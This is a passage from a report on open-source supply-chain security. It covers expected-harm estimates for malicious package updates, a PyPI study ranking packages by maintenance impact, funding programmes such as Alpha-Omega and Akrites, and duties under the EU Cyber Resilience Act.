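Harmful code can still run when a program loads the package, so these defaults help most on machines that install packages without using them, such as a build server that only assembles an application. If a developer installs a malicious version and then starts the program, the defaults delay the harmful code by perhaps a few minutes.

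## Deciding which packages to protect first

npm alone has more than 3 million packages, and nobody can afford to defend all of them closely. A defender choosing among them can start with a rough estimate of the harm from malicious updates:

expected harmful installations per year = yearly chance of compromise × installations per hour × hours exposed.

Suppose users install a package 100,000 times an hour, attackers have a 2% chance of compromising it in any year, and a malicious version stays available for three hours. The expected number of harmful installations is 0.02 × 100,000 × 3, or 6,000 a year. This is a long-run average, in which one year in 50 has 300,000 harmful installations and the rest have none.

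If AI raises the yearly chance to 10%, the estimate becomes 30,000. Better account security might halve that chance, and faster detection might cut the exposure to one hour.

| Situation | Yearly chance | Hours exposed | Expected harmful installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI raises the risk | 2% | 3 | 6,000 |
| After AI raises the risk | 10% | 3 | 30,000 |
| With better account security | 5% | 3 | 15,000 |
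| With faster detection | 10% | 1 | 10,000 |
| With both | 5% | 1 | 5,000 |

With both defences, the package ends up slightly safer than at the start. Account security alone prevents 15,000 installations and faster detection alone prevents 20,000, but together they prevent only 25,000 because each leaves fewer for the other to prevent. Someone with money for one more measure may therefore do better to spend it on a package that has no protection yet.

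The most installed package doesn't always have the highest expected harm either. For example, a package might have only 5,000 installations an hour and a 1% yearly chance of compromise, but a malicious version would go unnoticed for 52 days (1,248 hours), as event-stream's did. Its expected harm is 0.01 × 5,000 × 1,248, or 62,400 malicious installations a year.

### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate counts every installation equally. The malicious code in event-stream did nothing on nearly all the machines that received it, but one installation of a malicious LiteLLM release could expose a company's cloud credentials. A defender could multiply the estimate by the average damage per installation, but nobody has good figures for that.

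It also treats each compromise as a separate event. If each compromised package led to an average of 0.5 others of similar size, the total harm would be twice the estimate.

The yearly chance of compromise is the least certain number. Successful attacks on any one package are so rare that its history can't show whether the chance is 2% or 4%. The estimate can still help a defender compare two packages with similar protection by their installations and exposure, because the unknown chance affects both equally.

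Latent flaws need a different calculation. Only users whose programs can reach the flawed code are at risk, and each of them stays exposed until they install a fix.

### Which packages' upkeep matters most on PyPI

In *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner rank packages by how much each one's maintenance affects the rest of PyPI. Their data, from February 2026, cover 718,750 packages and about 2.07 million dependencies.

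Each package has a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on changes to its code and activity on its issues over the previous 90 days. The model assumes that a package benefits from its own maintenance and, equally, from that of everything it depends on directly or indirectly. The impact of a change in one package's score is therefore

impact = change in score × (package reach + 1),

where the 1 stands for the package itself. The researchers calculate this twice for every package, once for raising its score to 10 and once for dropping it to 0. They then divide by the total for all packages to get each package's share.

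The earlier five-package registry, with invented scores added, illustrates why the two calculations can favour different packages. In that registry, B and C depend on A, D depends on B, and E depends on C.

| Package | Score | Reach + 1 | Gain if the score rises to 10 | Loss if it drops to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
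| E | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

A's decline would do by far the most damage, but A is already in good shape, so improving it would achieve little. Extra work would achieve the most at B because its score is very low, even though it has less than half of A's reach.

In the real data, 730 packages, or 0.10% of PyPI, accounted for 80% of the possible gain and 82% of the possible loss. None of 10,000 random sets of the same size came close to either share. Random sets are a weak comparison because most packages have few or no dependents, but the concentration is still striking.

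Tsakpinis and colleagues then measured how much of the total impact Tidelift and two other existing support programmes could achieve. The other two were Ecosyste.ms, which runs a fund for widely used Python projects, and GitHub Sponsors, which lets anyone donate to a developer.

| Packages chosen by | Packages | Share of possible gain | Share of possible loss | With a single maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
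| The model | 730 | 80.0% | 82.2% | 42.6% |
| Tidelift (fully supported packages) | 277 | 22.7% | 38.7% | 36.5% |
| Ecosyste.ms | 97 | 25.9% | 38.0% | 23.7% |
| GitHub Sponsors | 20,433 | 27.9% | 36.7% | 26.2% |

The comparison favours the model, which selected its packages to score well on this measure. The differences among the other three are more informative. Ecosyste.ms has about as much impact with 97 packages as GitHub Sponsors has with more than 20,000. Donors on GitHub Sponsors choose developers they know or like, which is a poor way to find the packages that others depend on. GitHub stars were a similarly poor guide in the Rust simulation.

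Download rankings correlated only weakly (0.31, where 1 would mean identical order) with rankings of structural importance by PageRank, the random-walk method that Liu also used. Downloads were a good guide in the Rust simulation, but which ranking is better depends on whether a funder wants to protect published packages or the people who install them. The expected-harm estimate requires installation counts, so a funder concerned about malicious updates needs more than the dependency map.

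PageRank alone was a fairly good substitute for the full model. Its top 730 packages covered 70% of the possible gain and 85% of the possible loss, which was slightly more of the loss than the model's selection covered. A funder worried mainly about important packages becoming neglected could use this simpler ranking.

This analysis covers maintenance, not attacks. A package that already scores 10 has nothing to gain in the model, even if its only publisher reuses an old password. Attackers took over axios even though it was actively maintained. Conversely, a small package that was finished years ago can score 0 and seem to need urgent work when it doesn't. The researchers acknowledge that the score doesn't fully measure a project's health and that moving it to 0 or 10 in the model doesn't predict what real support would achieve.

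### What a limited budget can buy

The main ways to spend money on a package affect different parts of the problem.

| Spending on | Main effect | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|
| Paid maintenance | Faster fixes and less pressure to hand the package to a stranger | Nobody is available to do the work |
| AI audits | Finds latent flaws | Nobody can fix what the audit finds |
| Account security | Lowers the chance of a takeover | The attacker is already a maintainer |
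| Faster detection | Shortens the exposure to malicious updates | The harmful code stays quiet |
| Removing a dependency | Cuts the number of installations | Developers copy its code and never update the copy |

Account security and detection are often cheapest when a registry provides them, because they then cover every package and nobody has to rank packages. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund for open-source security, has paid for some of this work. In a statement published by the Linux Foundation (2026), a security director at Amazon Web Services credits the fund with helping the Rust Foundation introduce trusted publishing. The fund also supports the Eclipse Foundation, according to its *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025). Eclipse's registry for code-editor extensions now also offers trusted publishing.

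Running an AI audit now takes less effort than dealing with the reports it produces. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the OpenSSL team used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that the Linux kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws. Another audit of a famous project may therefore produce mostly duplicate reports. The money would probably do more good at a project that nobody has audited yet, if the budget also covers fixing the flaws found.

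Paid maintenance addresses the shortage of repair time, but it is expensive. In March 2026, seven AI and technology organisations gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another Linux Foundation project. An equal split among the model's 730 PyPI packages would give each about $17,000, well short of a developer's salary. Limiting the split to the 311 packages with a single maintainer would raise that to about $40,000. Even a list that covers only 0.1% of one registry is too long for every package to get a full-time maintainer, so funders have to consider some measure of need as well as importance.

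Funders can help more users with the same money by paying for security staff who serve many packages, since a grant to one package mostly helps that package's own users. A security engineer at a registry, for example, can improve the rules for every publisher. Alpha-Omega spent nearly $4.5 million on grants in 2024 and helped to staff security teams at ten organisations, including the foundations behind Python and much of JavaScript.

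Removing a dependency takes little work when the package is tiny. If a popular framework replaces a forty-line package with a function built into the language, everyone who installs the framework stops receiving that package through it. But if the framework's developers copy the package's code into their own project instead, they become responsible for fixing it.

### What the funding programmes have achieved

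The programmes publish plenty of results, but mostly counts of work done.

- OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists more than 60 critical projects with direct funding for security improvements, and 52 fixed vulnerabilities.
- OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* counts 24 security audits for almost 50 projects, which produced 231 findings with an effect on security. OSTIF is a non-profit organisation that arranges audits of open-source software.
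- GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund led to 191 new entries in the public catalogue of known flaws and dealt with more than 600 leaked secrets, according to daily.dev's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*.

We can't rank the programmes by these numbers, because none of them measures how many compromises the money prevented. A fixed flaw may have been trivial or severe, and some projects would have fixed theirs anyway. The number of leaked secrets is perhaps the most encouraging figure, because attackers have used credentials like these to spread from project to project.

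Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funds work on open-source infrastructure with public money. The *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* from its Sovereign Tech Fund draws on voluntary interviews with six of the nine projects in the first round. The interviews covered the experience of receiving support, so they helped the fund improve its contracts and selection, but they too couldn't show whether the software became safer.

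Better evidence on the effects of funding would be hard to get. In *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024), Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues point out that money can change why people contribute and alter the balance between volunteers and paid staff. A project might gain a paid developer and lose two volunteers who no longer feel needed. Tsakpinis and colleagues cite research in which donations did not consistently lead to more development. A funder could learn more by choosing at random among equally deserving applicants and comparing how quickly the funded and unfunded projects fix flaws over the next few years.

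### Whether a ranking helps attackers

Publishing a ranking of packages based on reach and authorship would give attackers little help, even though a list of the most important and least protected packages might also serve as a list of targets. As Liu notes, the dependency data behind such a ranking are public, and anyone can get the authorship data from the projects' repositories. An OpenSSF working group has already published a list of critical projects. Attackers can make their own ranking, and AI agents make that easier, so secrecy would mostly inconvenience donors and maintainers.

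The objection is much stronger when a list contains information that attackers can't easily get, such as which publishers lack two-factor authentication or which packages run inside power companies. The EU may soon hold information about where packages are used, because manufacturers will have to list the software components in their products. According to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), authorities can request these lists, even unpublished ones, and use them to assess dependencies across the EU. The Commission also plans to list the most exposed open-source dependencies.

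A funder can avoid most of the danger by publishing its method and totals, and telling maintainers privately about specific weaknesses. Outsiders could then check whether the selection was sensible without learning whose account is easiest to break into.

### Whether attackers would simply move on

If defenders protect the most prominent packages, attackers may turn to less visible ones. Suppose an attacker can run only one campaign and chooses among three packages with 30,000, 12,000 and 5,000 expected harmful installations. If defenders reduce the first figure to 5,000, the attacker switches to the second package. The harm still falls by 60%, but the reduction is 18,000 installations instead of 25,000.

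The outcome would be worse if the defenders reassigned people from the second package to the first. If a malicious version of the second package then stayed available three times as long, the expected harm would be 36,000, more than before the defenders acted.

Nobody seems to have measured how often attackers switch to less popular packages. In the simulation of coordinated pinning on npm, the protection remained fairly effective when attackers chose less popular targets. Worms such as Shai-Hulud don't select packages by popularity.

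AI probably makes it easier for attackers to switch to other packages, since searches take less effort and obscure packages become worth attacking. The best reply to the objection is to give every package basic protection through its registry and spend extra on the most important ones. Protecting only a short list would leave attackers too many good alternatives.

### Whether help can reach anyone

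Funding a package doesn't help if nobody can accept the money or do the work. *Weekend at Bernie's* (2026) surveyed critical packages from 16 package managers and sorted their 5,874 repositories by whether anyone was likely to respond to a problem.

| Status | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 48.8% | Regular changes, or a release in the past year |
| Dormant | 20.2% | Little development, but someone who can change the code did something in the past year |
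| Dead | 12.1% | Formally archived, or people raised issues or proposed changes and nobody with access responded |
| Unknown | 18.9% | No activity, and nobody had asked for anything |

The survey called a repository dead only if its owner had archived it or had failed to respond. Judging only by the age of the last commit would have produced more alarming numbers, but a small, finished package may need no changes and still have an attentive owner.

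Among the dead repositories, 243 had received at least one proposed change in the past year and accepted none. Some of these changes were fixes that only needed someone to approve them. Another 1,414 dead or dormant packages had only one account that could publish them. If that account's owner has lost the login, even a finished fix can't reach users under the package's name.

An abandoned package can also block a fix elsewhere. If it accepts only old versions of one of its dependencies, programs that use it may be unable to install the dependency's latest security release.

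Tsakpinis and colleagues found contact information for 96.6% of their 730 packages, though maintainers may not reply. Only 33.6% had a donation link. Programmes that rely on donations will therefore miss most of these packages unless someone contacts the maintainers and arranges another way to pay them.

Some maintainers may not want the help. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, warns in a ReversingLabs article that anything resembling oversight makes independent developers "walk away". This is his opinion, not data, but it fits what maintainers say about burnout. A grant with reporting duties and deadlines could make a hobby feel like a second job.

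Funders can provide labour instead of money. Akrites, a coalition that the Linux Foundation launched in June 2026, asks each member to lend one to ten engineers. It collects AI-generated reports, removes duplicates and helps maintainers with fixes. Its technical head had received thousands of reports by August and estimated that 30% were duplicates, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026).

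Akrites plans to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). In August, a participant on a security mailing list asked how many weeks of silence would make a maintainer inactive. The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied that an OpenSSF document might explain the method.

The definition matters because waiting too long leaves users exposed, while acting too soon takes a package away from a maintainer who is only on holiday. An attacker might also pretend to be a rescuer, as the person who took over event-stream did. If Akrites gained permanent publishing rights to hundreds of abandoned packages, its own accounts would become a new single point of failure. It would be safer for the registry to allow a single reviewed security release and leave ownership of the package unchanged.

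### Who is responsible under EU law

Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, so a volunteer who publishes a package generally owes its users nothing. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places most of the responsibility on companies that sell products containing the package. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU but not web services (Fermigier, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*), so much of the software that relies on shared packages, such as ordinary websites, falls outside it.

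The Act applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting in their products, as well as severe security incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the one on an incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

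These duties also cover products that were already on sale and continue after a manufacturer stops supporting them, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems, but they must report the ones they learn about.

Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Under Article 13, manufacturers will then have to take care when choosing outside components, including free ones. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell the maintainer and share the code for any fix it has written. This could help overloaded maintainers a good deal if companies send tested fixes and not just more reports.

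The Act places lighter duties on open-source stewards, organisations such as foundations that support projects over the long term. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* says they must have a security strategy, report vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities. They must report exploited flaws and severe incidents only to the extent that they take part in development. Fermigier reads the Act and the Commission's July 2026 guidance as largely exempting individual contributors and projects that make no money. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects regulators to follow it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

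*Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in June that OpenSSF had warned that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the deadline and unready for it. By mid-September, the EU had still not published the technical standards that manufacturers can use to show compliance, or set up the planned voluntary scheme for certifying the security of open-source software.

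The reporting rules will do little against a fast takeover. npm removed the malicious axios releases after about three hours, well before a 24-hour deadline. Reports could help more with attacks that stay hidden for weeks and with flawed code that remains in use for years, because authorities can warn other companies that use the same package.

The Act also doesn't require anyone to pay for a package's upkeep. A manufacturer can meet its duties by fixing its own copy and sharing the fix, even if the maintainer is absent and the original package stays unfixed. In June, the European Commission proposed an Open Source Maintenance Instrument to pay for the upkeep of essential components and for the capacity to continue abandoned projects under new management. Under its *Monitoring framework for open source* (2026), the Commission plans to measure success partly by the share of packages on its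 critical list that receive support. A package would count as soon as it received money, even if nobody had yet fixed a flaw or secured an account.
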